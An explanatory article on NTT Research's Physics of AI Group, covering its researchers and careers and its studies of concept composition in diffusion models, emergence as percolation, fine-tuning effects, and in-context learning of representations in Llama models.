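# Researchers of NTT Research's Physics of AI Group: Lubana, Park, Okawa and their collaborators

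## Who the researchers are, how they came to work together, and where they went

The Physics of Artificial Intelligence Group (PAI Group) is part of NTT Research, the Californian basic-research arm of the Japanese telecommunications company NTT. The physicist Hidenori Tanaka leads the group and moved his team to Harvard University's Center for Brain Science in 2022. The group studies neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots and image generators, much as natural scientists study magnets or animals. Its members measure a network's behaviour, disturb it, and look for laws that predict what it will do. "We study AI much like we study the human brain," Tanaka writes on NTT Research's *Physics of Artificial Intelligence Laboratories* page.

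When NTT Research (2025) announced the group, it compared AI with the steam engine, which worked before anyone had the thermodynamics to explain it. A neural network is a better subject than an engine or a brain in that an experimenter can record every quantity inside it and repeat its whole training with a single thing changed. But the laws of heat hold for every engine, while a regularity in one small network may not hold in a larger one or in one with different training data. So the researchers go back and forth between small networks that they train themselves and language models that companies have already released.

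Tanaka is a co-author of most of this work, but younger colleagues Ekdeep Singh Lubana, Maya Okawa, Core Francisco Park and Eric Bigelow did much of it. Robert Dick of the University of Michigan was a frequent co-author. Lubana has since left for Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models. Bigelow's recent work also lists Goodfire as an affiliation, and Park's lists a start-up called Prior Computers.

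### Four terms

Before a neural network produces an answer, each of its layers turns the input into a long list of numbers. The list for a given word, picture or idea is its *representation*. Each list is also a point in a space with many dimensions, so researchers can ask geometric questions about representations, such as which ideas lie close together and whether their arrangement matches anything in the world.

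That last question is hard to settle for a model trained on the internet, because nobody knows exactly what was in the data. In a *synthetic task*, researchers generate the training data themselves by known rules, so they can vary one factor at a time. For *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) used the coordinates of 5,075 real cities as a miniature world and wrote seven geometric problems about them, such as finding the distance between two cities or whether two line segments cross. The network receives each city only as an arbitrary code. A typical line of training text gives the codes of two cities and the distance between them, 769, but never their coordinates. If a simple read-out, called a probe, can recover a city's position from the network's internal activity, the network has built a map from the answers alone. But Park notes that "linear probing only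 surfaces what we look for", so probes can find a map in two networks that still differ considerably in other ways.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained network on a smaller, chosen set of data. It changes the network's weights, the internal settings that training adjusts, so its effects last. Park used it to add 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, together called Atlantis. Park tested whether a network that learns about Atlantis through one kind of problem can use the new cities in the other six.

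*In-context learning* leaves the weights alone. The network picks up a task from examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it, and loses the task when the prompt is gone. In one test by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, the prompt held sentences from financial news with their labels switched round, so that good news might carry the label "negative". The model had to work out the new code from the examples and apply it to the next sentence. (The activation steering of the title is another way to change behaviour without retraining: the experimenter adds a chosen vector to the model's internal activity while it runs.)

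### From an optics laboratory to a brain-science centre

Tanaka came to neural networks from the physics of soft and living matter. According to the CV on his website, he studied physics at Kyoto, earned a doctorate in applied physics at Harvard in 2018, and spent the next year as a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford with Surya Ganguli and Daniel Fisher. His early papers are about self-replicating clusters of particles and the spread of engineered genes across space. A 2019 paper with Ganguli and others used deep networks to explain how the retina predicts upcoming visual input. He then turned to studying the networks themselves.

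Tanaka joined NTT Research's Physics & Informatics (PHI) Lab in 2020. The lab mainly worked on new kinds of computing hardware, much of it optical, and its interest in AI began with energy use, because a brain runs on far less power than a large language model. His first papers there were about the mechanics of training. One examined what a network's symmetries imply for how it learns, much as Emmy Noether's theorem links symmetries to conserved quantities in physics. Another gave a method for pruning a network, or removing connections it can do without, before it has seen any data. The pruning paper had over 750 citations within four years, by NTT's count. Neither paper had much to do with chatbots' beliefs or behavior, which the group took up after it began working with psychologists.

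That contact grew out of a 2021 joint research agreement between NTT Research and Harvard's Center for Brain Science. Tanaka's team moved to the center in March 2022. On April 11, 2024, NTT Research (2024) announced that its charitable foundation would fund a fellowship program there in the "physics of intelligence". The gift was for two years, with a possible three more, and would total a little over $1.7 million if fully renewed. It can pay for two postdoctoral researchers as well as equipment, travel and visiting speakers.

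Harvard keeps full control over how the fund is run, according to the company's release. Harvard Gazette's *Gift establishes new program in physics of intelligence* gives the same financial terms in nearly the same words but omits the statement about control. The program is now called the CBS-NTT Program in Physics of Intelligence, and its director is Tanaka, who is also the company's group leader. The university therefore administers the money, but the program's director works for the donor's parent company, which is relevant when a paper lists the program and the company together.

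The PAI Group dates from April 10, 2025, when NTT Research separated Tanaka's team from the PHI Lab. The announcement named Tanaka, Okawa and Lubana as the core team and set out three aims: to understand the mechanisms of AI well enough to build ethics in from the start, rather than add it afterwards by fine-tuning, as developers do now; to create controllable settings in which one can watch an AI learn step by step; and to repair trust between people and machines. The published studies most resemble the second aim. NTT has since begun to call the group a "lab" on its website, though its press office still wrote "group" in July 2026.

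### The people

Lubana is an author on more of these papers than anyone except Tanaka. He received his doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science from the University of Michigan in 2024, but he had been publishing with Tanaka since 2021, and NTT still described him as an intern in the spring of 2024. According to the biography in Future of Life Institute's *Ekdeep Singh Lubana*, his thesis was about the points at which attempts to regulate AI by its risks could fail. One such point is emergence, the sudden appearance of an ability as training, data or model size grows. A regulator who tests a model before an ability emerges learns little about the model afterward. Another is that developers who try to patch a vulnerability in a finished model may leave it in place.

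Those are safety questions, which helps to explain why a group with a background in physics spent so much effort on them. After the doctorate, Lubana became a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Brain Science, advised by Tanaka and David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who works on AI safety. The three had already worked with Bigelow and Dick on *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, a 2023 paper about the different mechanisms by which networks can reach the same answers. Those five made up nearly the whole later circle of collaborators. Lubana has also published a separate line of work on interpretability tools, which researchers use to read a model's internal activity.

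Robert Dick is a computer engineer at Michigan whose field is embedded systems, the small, low-power computers inside other devices. He co-wrote papers with Lubana and Tanaka from 2021 to 2025. In 2021 the three wrote about normalization, a routine step that keeps a network's internal numbers within a workable range. Doctoral supervisors and students usually publish together in this way, but co-authorship does not prove that Dick supervised Lubana. He also co-wrote many of the group's papers about artificial data, including the 2023 study of how image generators learn to combine familiar concepts in new ways.

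Okawa, a scientist at NTT Research, was a joint first author of that image-generation study and was in residence at the Center for Brain Science by 2024. Her later work moves from single models to what models have in common with human minds and crowds. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026), which she wrote alone, applies equations that physicists devised for magnets to groups of language models that debate to reach a decision. She lists both the CBS-NTT Program and the PAI Group as her affiliations on the paper. She and Tanaka remain from the original core team of three.

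Park took the least direct route to the group. As an undergraduate in South Korea, he built a data-recording system for an experiment that searched for axions, hypothetical particles that might make up dark matter. His CV lists a physics doctorate at Harvard, begun in 2019, with four advisers: the neuroscientist Aravinthan Samuel, the astronomers Douglas Finkbeiner and Cecilia Garraffo, and Tanaka. He wrote software to track individual neurons in a worm's brain as the worm moved and bent. He also helped speed up electron microscopy of brain tissue sevenfold by using a machine-learning program to choose which areas to image again more carefully, and he reconstructed maps of dark matter from the positions of galaxies.

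The dark-matter maps came from diffusion models, the same family of image generators that Okawa and Lubana were then studying, so Park went from using these models to studying them. He began working with Tanaka and Lubana in February 2024 and spent that summer as an intern at NTT Research. In November, as a candidate for the CBS-NTT fellowship, he gave a talk titled "Towards a Neuroethology of AI". Neuroethology is the study of how nervous systems produce an animal's natural behaviour.

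Bigelow and Tomer Ullman, both of Harvard's psychology department, brought expertise in psychology to the collaboration. Ullman is a professor there and is also affiliated with the Center for Brain Science. Their first joint paper with Tanaka, Lubana and Dick, which appeared in 2024, studied how language models continue random-looking sequences of two symbols. Psychologists have long given people similar problems because the patterns people see in such sequences reveal what they expected to find. Bigelow's later work similarly treats a model's answers as evidence of a belief and describes mathematically how that belief should change.

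Several other names recur. Yongyi Yang led a theoretical paper on how networks learn and combine concepts. Kento Nishi studied how representations form and how later changes can wreck them. Andrew Lee was a joint first author, with Park, Lubana and Yang, of a study in which a language model's representations rearrange to match a map hidden in the prompt. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard also worked on that study and co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field. Gautam Reddy was a scientist in the PHI Lab before he became an assistant professor at Princeton. Kyogo Kawaguchi wrote a 2025 paper with Lubana, Dick and Tanaka that uses percolation, the physics of how scattered links join into a connected whole, to explain why new abilities appear suddenly.

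### Where they went

Much of the evidence about who works where comes from the affiliations listed on papers. By convention, an affiliation records where an author did the work, and a paper can take a year or more to reach a conference, so it may be out of date by then. NTT Research's release *How Do AI Systems Form Beliefs, Organize Knowledge, Learn More Efficiently* (July 6, 2026) lists Lubana under the CBS-NTT Program and the PAI Group for a paper on how language models organize emotions, but only under Goodfire for the paper on belief dynamics. The affiliations differ because the two papers come from different periods of his career.

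Better evidence dates his move to between April and October 2025. NTT listed him as part of the core team on April 10. Goodfire's call for research fellows, which closed on October 31, lists him among the researchers whose projects the fellows could join. His topic was the "dynamics of representations", and one of the two example papers was his study with Park, Lee and Yang from his Harvard years. That autumn he lectured for Goodfire in a Stanford course taught by Ganguli, Tanaka's former adviser. Goodfire's *Stanford Guest Lectures* describes his approach as one of "model systems", similar to how neuroscientists study worms or flies in place of animals that are harder to study.

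Lubana also kept using the method after he moved. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), on which he is the last author, adds a comparison task to a model's training data at chosen frequencies and measures how well the model learns it. It proposes that updates from common tasks undo what a small model has learned from a rare task before the model sees that task again, while a larger model retains part of what it learned and can build on it. An experiment like this, which adds one known task and varies one setting, would have fitted easily into the Harvard program.

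Bigelow's position at Goodfire is less clear. The March 2026 version of the belief-dynamics paper lists Bigelow's affiliations as Goodfire, Harvard psychology and NTT Research, in that order, and NTT's July release lists the same three. A machine-written video summary on Summify describes Bigelow as a fellow at Goodfire. This is weak evidence, but it would fit the company's fellowship program, which lasts three months and can lead to a permanent post. Daniel Wurgaft, who shares first authorship of the paper, is also listed under both Goodfire and a university, Stanford.

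Park's 2026 paper on the miniature world of cities lists three affiliations: the Center for Brain Science, the CBS-NTT Program and Prior Computers, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Prior Computers calls itself "the machine psychology company" and promises to make the behaviour of AI understandable, predictable and controllable. In February, *Startups Target the Tricky Task of Making AI Seem More Human* (Renbarger, 2026) reported that the company's founders were researchers and engineers from Harvard's psychology department, the Center for Brain Science and a brain-research center at MIT, and that they wanted to predict what people will do in a given setting. Park may be a founder, since he comes from one of those places, but the article does not name him, the company's description of itself mentions no staff, and his role there is not public.

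## Small models trained on artificial data: how abilities appear and how new facts are absorbed

Lubana began his 2025 guest lecture at Stanford by asking what counts as an explanation of how a language model works. According to Goodfire, he argued that the different answers amount to three levels of analysis, then made the case for studying "model systems", as biologists do with flies and worms. In AI, the simplest model system is a small network trained on artificial data. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa, Lubana and colleagues had already argued for using simple systems to generate hypotheses that researchers then test on larger ones.

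Results from a small network may not hold in a large one. Okawa and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to medicine, where a mechanism found in mice does not translate directly into a treatment for people. The problem may be worse for networks, because mice and people share much of their biology by descent. A small network may have the same basic design and training method as a large one, but it is trained on different data, and the group's own experiments show that the data largely determine what a network learns and when. The small-model results are therefore stronger evidence where someone has found the same effect in richer material. The group looked for such effects in photographs of faces, in children's stories and, in its study of maps hidden in prompts, in a released language model.

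### Combining familiar concepts

Image generators can combine some familiar concepts but not others. Okawa and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, drew lizards in novel colors, but when asked for a panda in an unusual color, it tended to change the background or lighting instead. It is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps.

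To control which combinations a network saw, the team trained its own diffusion model on 5,000 pictures of single objects. Each object was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which makes eight combinations, each specified by a three-digit code. The training data contained four of them: the large red circle and the three that differ from it in one respect. The team then tested the network on the other four.

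By the fourth pass through the data, the network could draw roughly the right shapes and sizes, but until about the tenth it drew nearly everything in red, the majority color. Around the twentieth pass, it could draw unseen blue objects that differed in one respect from something in the training data. The small blue triangle, which differs in two respects from anything in the training data, appeared rather suddenly around the fortieth pass.

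The team's explanation is arithmetical. A picture of a small blue triangle is right only if its size, color and shape are all right, so the score for the whole picture is the product of the scores for the three concepts. If each concept's score is 0.5, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. At 0.7 it is 0.34, and at 0.9 it is 0.73. Raising each concept's score by 0.2 therefore adds 0.22 to the product the first time and 0.39 the second. With ten concepts instead of three, the product would be 0.001 if each score were 0.5, and only 0.35 if each were 0.9.

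Okawa and colleagues also modeled how long a network takes to acquire all the abilities a task needs. They assume that the task needs *n* separate abilities, that the network acquires each with probability *p* at every training step, and that it never forgets one. The probability that it has all of them after *t* steps is then (1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.01 and *n* is 10, this is about 1 percent after 100 steps, 60 percent after 300 and 94 percent after 500. The waiting time grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so a network that keeps acquiring simple abilities should soon be able to combine them in many ways.

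Other researchers, notably Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues in 2023, had argued that abilities only seem to appear suddenly because scoring is strict, and that the jump vanishes when a test gives partial credit. The experiment with shapes partly supports this, because the average of the three concept scores rises much more smoothly than their product. But partial credit can also mislead, as Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) show in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* with the example of adding 10 and 11. A score that compares answers digit by digit rates 22 and 11 as equally good, although 22 is much closer to the correct answer, 21.

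Still, the multiplication is partly built into the 2023 result, since the researchers defined accuracy as a product. The model also learned color well after shape and size, so the sudden appearance of the small blue triangle reflects that delay as well as the multiplication. The order of learning depends less on how accuracy was defined. The model learned the combinations nearest to the training data first, and this mostly held in a set of celebrity photographs, where the concepts were gender, smiling and hair color. One unseen combination was learned early, which the team attributed to the larger number of women in the photographs.

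The same experiments showed how such learning fails. In one training set, the network learned to associate small size with triangles, and it then drew small triangles when the code specified small circles. Fine-tuning on the missing combinations did not fix this, and in some cases it overwrote concepts the network had already learned. The team also varied how many examples of a concept the network saw. About ten pictures of large blue circles were enough for it to start changing colors, while shape required more examples and had a clear threshold. Okawa and colleagues suggest that developers who filter harmful images out of training data may not need to catch every one, as long as the number left stays below the threshold. Experiments on circles and triangles cannot establish what that number would be.

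### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

When a network draws the wrong picture, it may be unable to draw the right one, or the prompt may fail to bring the ability out. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found a way to distinguish these two cases. They trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, with 2,048 pictures of each, and tested them on small blue circles. They tracked training in what they call concept space, a graph with one axis for each concept. Here the axes showed how often the model got the color and the size right.

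A network's path through this space first headed for one of the combinations in the training data, so that a request for a small blue circle might produce a large blue one. Then it turned sharply toward the correct corner. The first wrong answer depended on the concept signal, the team's term for how much a picture changes when a concept changes. The more the red and blue differed, the sooner the network learned color, and the same was true of size.

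The researchers suspected that the network acquired the ability at the bend, well before its pictures were right. They tested copies of the network saved at different points in training, using two methods. In the first, they exaggerated the prompt. For example, if the code for the color was 0.4 red, 0.4 green and 0.6 blue, they entered 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7. The second was a form of activation steering, in which they added the component for a concept such as "blue" to the network's activations. Both methods produced small blue circles in all five training runs from about step 6,000. With ordinary prompts, some runs needed about 8,000 steps and others never succeeded.

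Neither intervention worked before the bend, which suggests that the interventions were not doing the drawing themselves. Park and colleagues also put the finished network's prompt-processing part into copies saved earlier in training. These copies drew the right pictures from about the same point in training at which the other two methods began to work. After the bend, it seems the network mainly had to learn how to connect the prompt to an ability it already had.

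Vague captions lengthened the delay before ordinary prompts worked. When the team removed the color word from half of the captions for red triangles, exaggerated prompts still produced blue triangles after about 1,000 training steps, while ordinary prompts failed in three of five runs even after 2,000. When the team removed the word from all of those captions, the network drew only red triangles. With the celebrity photographs, ordinary prompts did not produce women in hats within two million steps, but steering did from about 500,000.

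A failed prompt does not show that a model lacks the ability being tested. But the researchers knew which ability they were looking for and which internal component to add, and people testing large models often know neither.

### More than one object

The 2023 and 2024 studies now seem to have tested an easy case. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* that both used pictures of single objects and let properties such as color vary continuously, which gives a network many combinations to learn from. On a standard test, text-to-image models score above 80 percent with one object but often below 50 percent with several.

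Jeong and colleagues trained networks on artificial scenes of up to ten spheres and cubes. The scenes included every color, number and position, but left out certain pairings, such as a particular color with a particular number. As more pairings were withheld, the networks' ability to produce the missing ones collapsed. Assigning colors to objects in new combinations was easiest, counting was harder, and spatial relations were hardest. This qualifies the multiplicative account, since learning every part is necessary but not always enough for a network to combine them.

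*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, by Bradley at Apple, offers a reason why. Bradley tested whether diffusion models can draw more objects than any training picture contained, and found that only some can. At each step, a diffusion model computes how to adjust every pixel. In the models that succeeded, each pixel's adjustment depended on only a few other pixels and a few parts of the prompt, so the model could handle one region of the picture without the rest. The models that failed lacked this locality, and when Bradley imposed it on one of them, that model succeeded too. Bradley also proved that this kind of locality is mathematically equivalent to a particular form of composition. The work supplies a mechanism that the earlier studies lacked, and its intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation would be.

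### Emergence as percolation

Okawa and colleagues took the separate concepts as given. In a 2025 conference paper, Lubana and colleagues studied how a network learns which things belong together. They also proposed a stricter definition of emergence than sudden improvement on one task. Several tasks must improve at the same time, when the network has picked up some structure in the data that those tasks rely on.

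For this, they invented a language with an English-like grammar, 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. An entity can have only the properties of its own class, much as a man can walk but a telephone cannot. The training data paired each entity with only 15 percent of the properties its class allows. A small language model learned to write sentences in this language, unscramble them and write sentences containing given words.

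The network mastered the grammar within about 100 training steps. At about 1,000 steps it went from almost no success to perfect accuracy in matching verbs with subjects and objects, and soon afterward it improved suddenly at unscrambling and building sentences. It was slowest to learn which descriptions suit which entities. The team estimated that a network that only remembered the pairs it had seen would score about 15 percent on this task, or 20 at most. The trained network reached 30 to 35 percent, so it must have inferred some pairs it had never seen.

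Lubana and colleagues propose that a neural network begins to infer unseen pairs of things and properties at the point of percolation, when the pairs in its training data link up into one large connected group. Suppose the data include a man who walks, a man who is stoic and a lawyer who walks, but no stoic lawyer. The lawyer is still linked to being stoic, because the lawyer and the man both walk and the man can be stoic. If only a telephone rings in the data, no such chain connects the lawyer to ringing.

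The threshold is easy to derive for a random graph with two sides. Let there be *n*₁ entities and *n*₂ properties, and let each possible link between them exist with probability *p*. An entity then has about *n*₂*p* properties, and each of those leads to about *n*₁*p* other entities. Two steps along the links therefore turn one entity into about *n*₁*n*₂*p*² entities. If that number is below 1, the chains die out. If it is above 1, they keep growing until they take in a sizable share of the graph. (The argument ignores chains that loop back on themselves, which are rare while links are scarce.) The threshold is where the number equals 1:

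*n*₁*n*₂*p*² = 1, so *p* = 1/√(*n*₁*n*₂).

With 400 entities and 10,000 properties, *p* is 1/√(400 × 10,000), or 1/2,000. At that point, an entity has five properties on average and a property has 0.2 entities, and the product of these averages is 1. The graph contains about 2,000 of the four million possible links, so a network might need to see very little of the data before it could work out the rest.

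In general, the number of links at the threshold is √(*n*₁*n*₂). Since a network sees new pairs as it trains, the theory predicts that the training time it needs will grow with the square root of the number of properties, so four times as many properties should take twice as long. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on languages with different numbers of properties. For matching descriptions to entities, the turning points lined up as predicted when they divided the training time by the square root of the number of properties. This confirms how the threshold grows with the number of properties, but the team did not test whether the turning point comes at the exact number of links in the formula.

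The time networks took to begin unscrambling descriptive sentences did not follow the rule. It grew as the number of properties to the power 1.5, so quadrupling the properties made it eight times as long. When the researchers doubled the number of entities to 1,800, the exponent rose to nearly 2. They have no explanation for either exponent. The theory predicts when a network learns the structure of the data but not when it learns to use that structure.

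### What fine-tuning changes

Developers usually fine-tune a network before releasing it, often to stop it from doing something. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues, including Lubana, Dick and Tanaka, examined how fine-tuning affects the abilities a network already has. They trained small networks to count letters in a string, mostly the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned them to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a network could get the right answer by counting *a*s and adding one.

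Networks with little earlier training on *b* kept the old ability and added a thin layer on top of it, which the researchers call a wrapper. After fine-tuning in small steps, as is common in practice, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the counting of *a*s. A probe could still read the number of *a*s from the network's internal activity. Fine-tuning in larger steps, with no shortcut in the data, changed the network more deeply.

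Jain and colleagues then experimented on language models that write simple children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. For comparison, they gave the same final training to a model that had never been trained on twists. In the fairest comparison, the models all started with twists in 12 percent of their stories. After 300 steps, two models that had supposedly lost the ability wrote twists in 69 and 81 percent, against 44 percent for the model that had never been trained on them. The researchers warn that if safety training works the same way, a user could accidentally undo it while fine-tuning a model for an unrelated purpose.

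### A hundred new cities

Park's study of the miniature world of 5,075 cities uses fine-tuning to teach a network new facts, whereas those experiments used it to change what a network does. Before adding his invented cities, Park examined how networks represented the real ones. Networks trained on only one of the seven geometric problems arranged the same cities very differently depending on the problem. Training on distances produced thread-like shapes, training on angles produced a curved surface, and training on compass directions produced scattered fragments.

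Training on several problems made the arrangements more alike. Park compared networks using a standard similarity index, on which 1 is a perfect match. Networks that had learned two or three problems each scored about 0.85 in their later layers, even when they had no problem in common. This is some evidence for the idea that fewer representations work as the number of tasks grows, so networks trained on many tasks end up with similar ones. Networks could not learn one of the problems, judging whether two line segments cross, when they trained on it alone, but they learned it when Park paired it with any other. In a network that learned all seven problems, a simple projection of the internal activity showed a recognizable map of the world.

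How widely such a network could use new cities depended on the problem used to teach them. Park fine-tuned it on 100,000 examples of one problem that included the 100 cities of Atlantis, mixed with some of the original data so that it would not forget the old cities. After training on angles, the network could use Atlantis to a significant degree in all the other problems, but after training on distances, it could use Atlantis only for distances.

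Park then tried all 21 pairs of problems. As a baseline, he assumed that fine-tuning on a pair would do as well on each problem as the better of its two members had done alone. The pairs that fell clearly short all included distance, so adding distance examples made the results worse. Park also trained a probe on 4,000 of the real cities and used it to locate Atlantis. Its errors were nearly ten times larger when the fine-tuning had included distance. A network that had Atlantis in its data from the beginning placed it as accurately as any other city, so the location in the middle of the ocean did not cause the errors.

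Park calls distance a "divergent" task, meaning that a network trained on it alone forms an unusual representation. He suggests that fine-tuning on such a task stores new facts in parts of the network's activity that the other tasks do not use. A network can thus rely on one shared map when it answers questions and still fail to update that map when it learns. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning can produce the right answers while leaving the underlying representation mostly unchanged. But the evidence is correlational, and Park did not test whether making the distance task less unusual would remove the harm. It also comes from small networks of a single design, and only one of the seven tasks was divergent, so it remains unclear whether divergence or some other peculiarity of the distance task causes the harm.

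## Measurements of existing language models: representations that change with the prompt, emotions and group debate

Park's city networks built their map during training. In an earlier study, *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an already trained language model formed a map while it read a single prompt containing a synthetic task. Other researchers have since reproduced the result several times, but they disagree about what it means.

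### A grid hidden in a list of words

The team placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird", "milk" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. Starting from one word, they repeatedly moved to a random neighbor above, below or beside the current one, and wrote down each word they reached. The resulting list, up to 1,400 words long, was the whole prompt, with no mention of a grid. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, and the team checked the main results on four other models from the Llama and Gemma families.

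They looked for the grid inside the model by taking its internal activity at one layer for the last 50 words of the prompt and averaging it separately for each of the 16 words. This gave 16 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the points differed most, and plotted the points along the first two.

They made these plots for prompts of 200, 400 and 1,400 words. By 1,400 words, the points at layer 26 of 32 formed a recognizable grid, somewhat squeezed at the edges, with each word beside its neighbors. The method also worked for a honeycomb of 30 words and for a ring of ten fruits and vegetables, where the prompt listed random pairs of neighbors instead of a walk. With the ring prompt, the points for "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as expected from their ordinary meanings, but on opposite sides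 by layer 26, matching their positions in the ring.

Park and colleagues measured accuracy as the total probability that the model gave to words that could legally come next. As the prompt got longer, accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster. The sudden reorganization that the paper reports is a bend in this curve, not a jump, and two straight lines fit the accuracy well when prompt length is on a logarithmic scale. On larger grids, of up to 144 words, the bend came at longer prompts.

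When words already had a strong order, that order persisted in the model's activity. The team arranged the seven days of the week on a ring in shuffled order, but the first two directions in the activity still showed the ordinary calendar circle, and the shuffled ring appeared in the third and fourth. With a long enough prompt, the model still followed the shuffled order in its answers, so the largest pattern in a model's activity doesn't necessarily determine its behavior.

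### The energy account

To measure how well the points match a map, Park and colleagues used Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbors:

*E* = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²

Here *h*ᵢ is the average activity for word *i*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbors and 0 if not. For example, four words could form a ring in the order apple, bird, sand, milk, and back to apple. If their average activities are at the corners of a square in that order, with sides of length 1, each of the four links contributes 1 and the energy is 4. If bird and sand trade places, two of the links become diagonals with a squared length of 2, and the energy rises to 6. These figures count each link once, while the formula counts it in both directions and so gives double these totals.

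The energy would be lowest, at zero, if all four words collapsed to the same point, but that would not be a map. To exclude that case, suppose each word gets a number, the four numbers add up to zero, and their squares add up to 1. The lowest possible energy is then 2. Two lists that reach it, at right angles to each other, are (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½), both in ring order. Using the first list as horizontal positions and the second as vertical ones puts the words at the corners of a square, in the right order. Park and colleagues proved more generally that if a model's representations minimize this energy without collapsing, plotting them along their first two principal components will reproduce the graph.

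In the experiments, the energy fell as the prompt grew and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb. The team proposed that the model in effect minimizes energy to find the right structure. They also suggested that the bend occurs because a map can appear only when the links join into one connected piece. If the prompt has so far linked only apple with bird and sand with milk, the list (½, ½, −½, −½) has zero energy, but it only separates the two pairs and gives no map. They compare this to the percolation model of Lubana and colleagues, but call the analogy "still loose" because testing it would take graphs that differ in size at least a hundredfold.

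Two of the authors soon revised the account. In *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) argue that falling energy is a consequence and "not the fundamental cause", because it does not explain why a model would lower its energy or why it stops short of zero. They start instead from attention, the mechanism by which a model brings information from earlier words to the current one. If each word attends partly to itself and partly to its neighbors on the graph, every layer averages neighbors together. Differences between neighbors fade, while the broad differences across the graph that form the map persist.

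Their proof assumes these attention patterns, which accounted for over 70 percent of the attention connections that Yang and colleagues measured in a real model. The theory also predicts that a model will tolerate errors in the prompt. When they replaced 1 percent of the steps in a walk with random jumps, the model's own predictions eventually stopped breaking the rules of the graph.

### Is the model only copying?

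A much simpler process could also produce correct answers. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbors, so a model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word, such as "apple", and repeats the word after it will always be right. To test this, Park and colleagues calculated how accuracy would grow if the model answered perfectly once it had seen the current word before. With *n* words drawn at random, the chance of having seen it within *l* words is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*l*, or 64 percent after 50 words when *n* is 50. Llama's accuracy did not follow this curve, or a similar one that required two sightings. This rules out perfect copying after one or two sightings, but not copying that becomes more reliable with each repetition, which would not follow those curves either.

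Language models do contain such a mechanism, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied at Anthropic in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Attention works through many separate units called heads (Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024), and an induction circuit combines two kinds. A previous-token head adds information to each word about the word before it. When "apple" appears again, an induction head can find the word marked as preceded by "apple" and make the model more likely to predict that word next. Induction heads appear during training just as the model's errors drop sharply. According to *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), researchers widely cite this as evidence that these heads underlie in-context learning in general.

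In March 2026, Arditi argued in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that these circuits explain both the accuracy and the map. Arditi switched off selected heads in Llama 3.1 8B and measured accuracy on the grid, which was about 0.90 with the model intact.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
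| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

Switching off the 32 induction heads left the map intact, while switching off the 32 previous-token heads disrupted it. So a model can have the map and still do badly at the task.

On this account, the map is a side effect of the previous-token heads. In a random walk, the word before "apple" is always one of its neighbors, so the heads always add a trace of a neighbor to "apple", and its average over many appearances contains traces of them all. The ring of four words shows why this produces a map. Suppose the words start with unrelated vectors of length 1, all at right angles, as random vectors in thousands of dimensions very nearly are. The squared distance between every pair is then 2. Adding to each word's vector the average of its two neighbors' vectors reduces the squared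 distance between neighbors to 1 but leaves it at 2 between opposite words, which places the four words at the corners of a square. Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors on the grid, and a single round of mixing arranged them into a clear grid.

Arditi also acknowledges two gaps in this explanation. Real heads transform what they copy instead of simply adding it, and previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, yet the map appears late. The late appearance is the more serious gap, because Park and colleagues always averaged over the last 50 words, so a longer prompt did not give them more appearances of each word to average. Arditi suggests that the repeated averaging across layers described by Yang and colleagues may give a fuller explanation. Their paper predates the criticism but is the closest thing to a reply from the original team. It describes its attention patterns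 as a generalization of induction heads, so the two accounts of how the map forms are close, and the dispute is mainly over whether the model uses the map.

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, tested that by deleting the map. Ransome reproduced the grid, found the three directions that captured most of the map over ten runs, and removed them from the model's activity. Accuracy fell from 89.4 to 69.5 percent, while removing three random directions had no effect. Switching off 32 of the previous-token heads reduced accuracy to 28 percent, and doing both reduced it to 20 percent, close to the 18.8 percent expected by chance. Ransome concludes that the map is a significant part of how these heads help the model. But the deleted directions are the ones that best distinguish the 16 words, so without them the model may confuse one word with another,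 which would also hurt a circuit that only copies.

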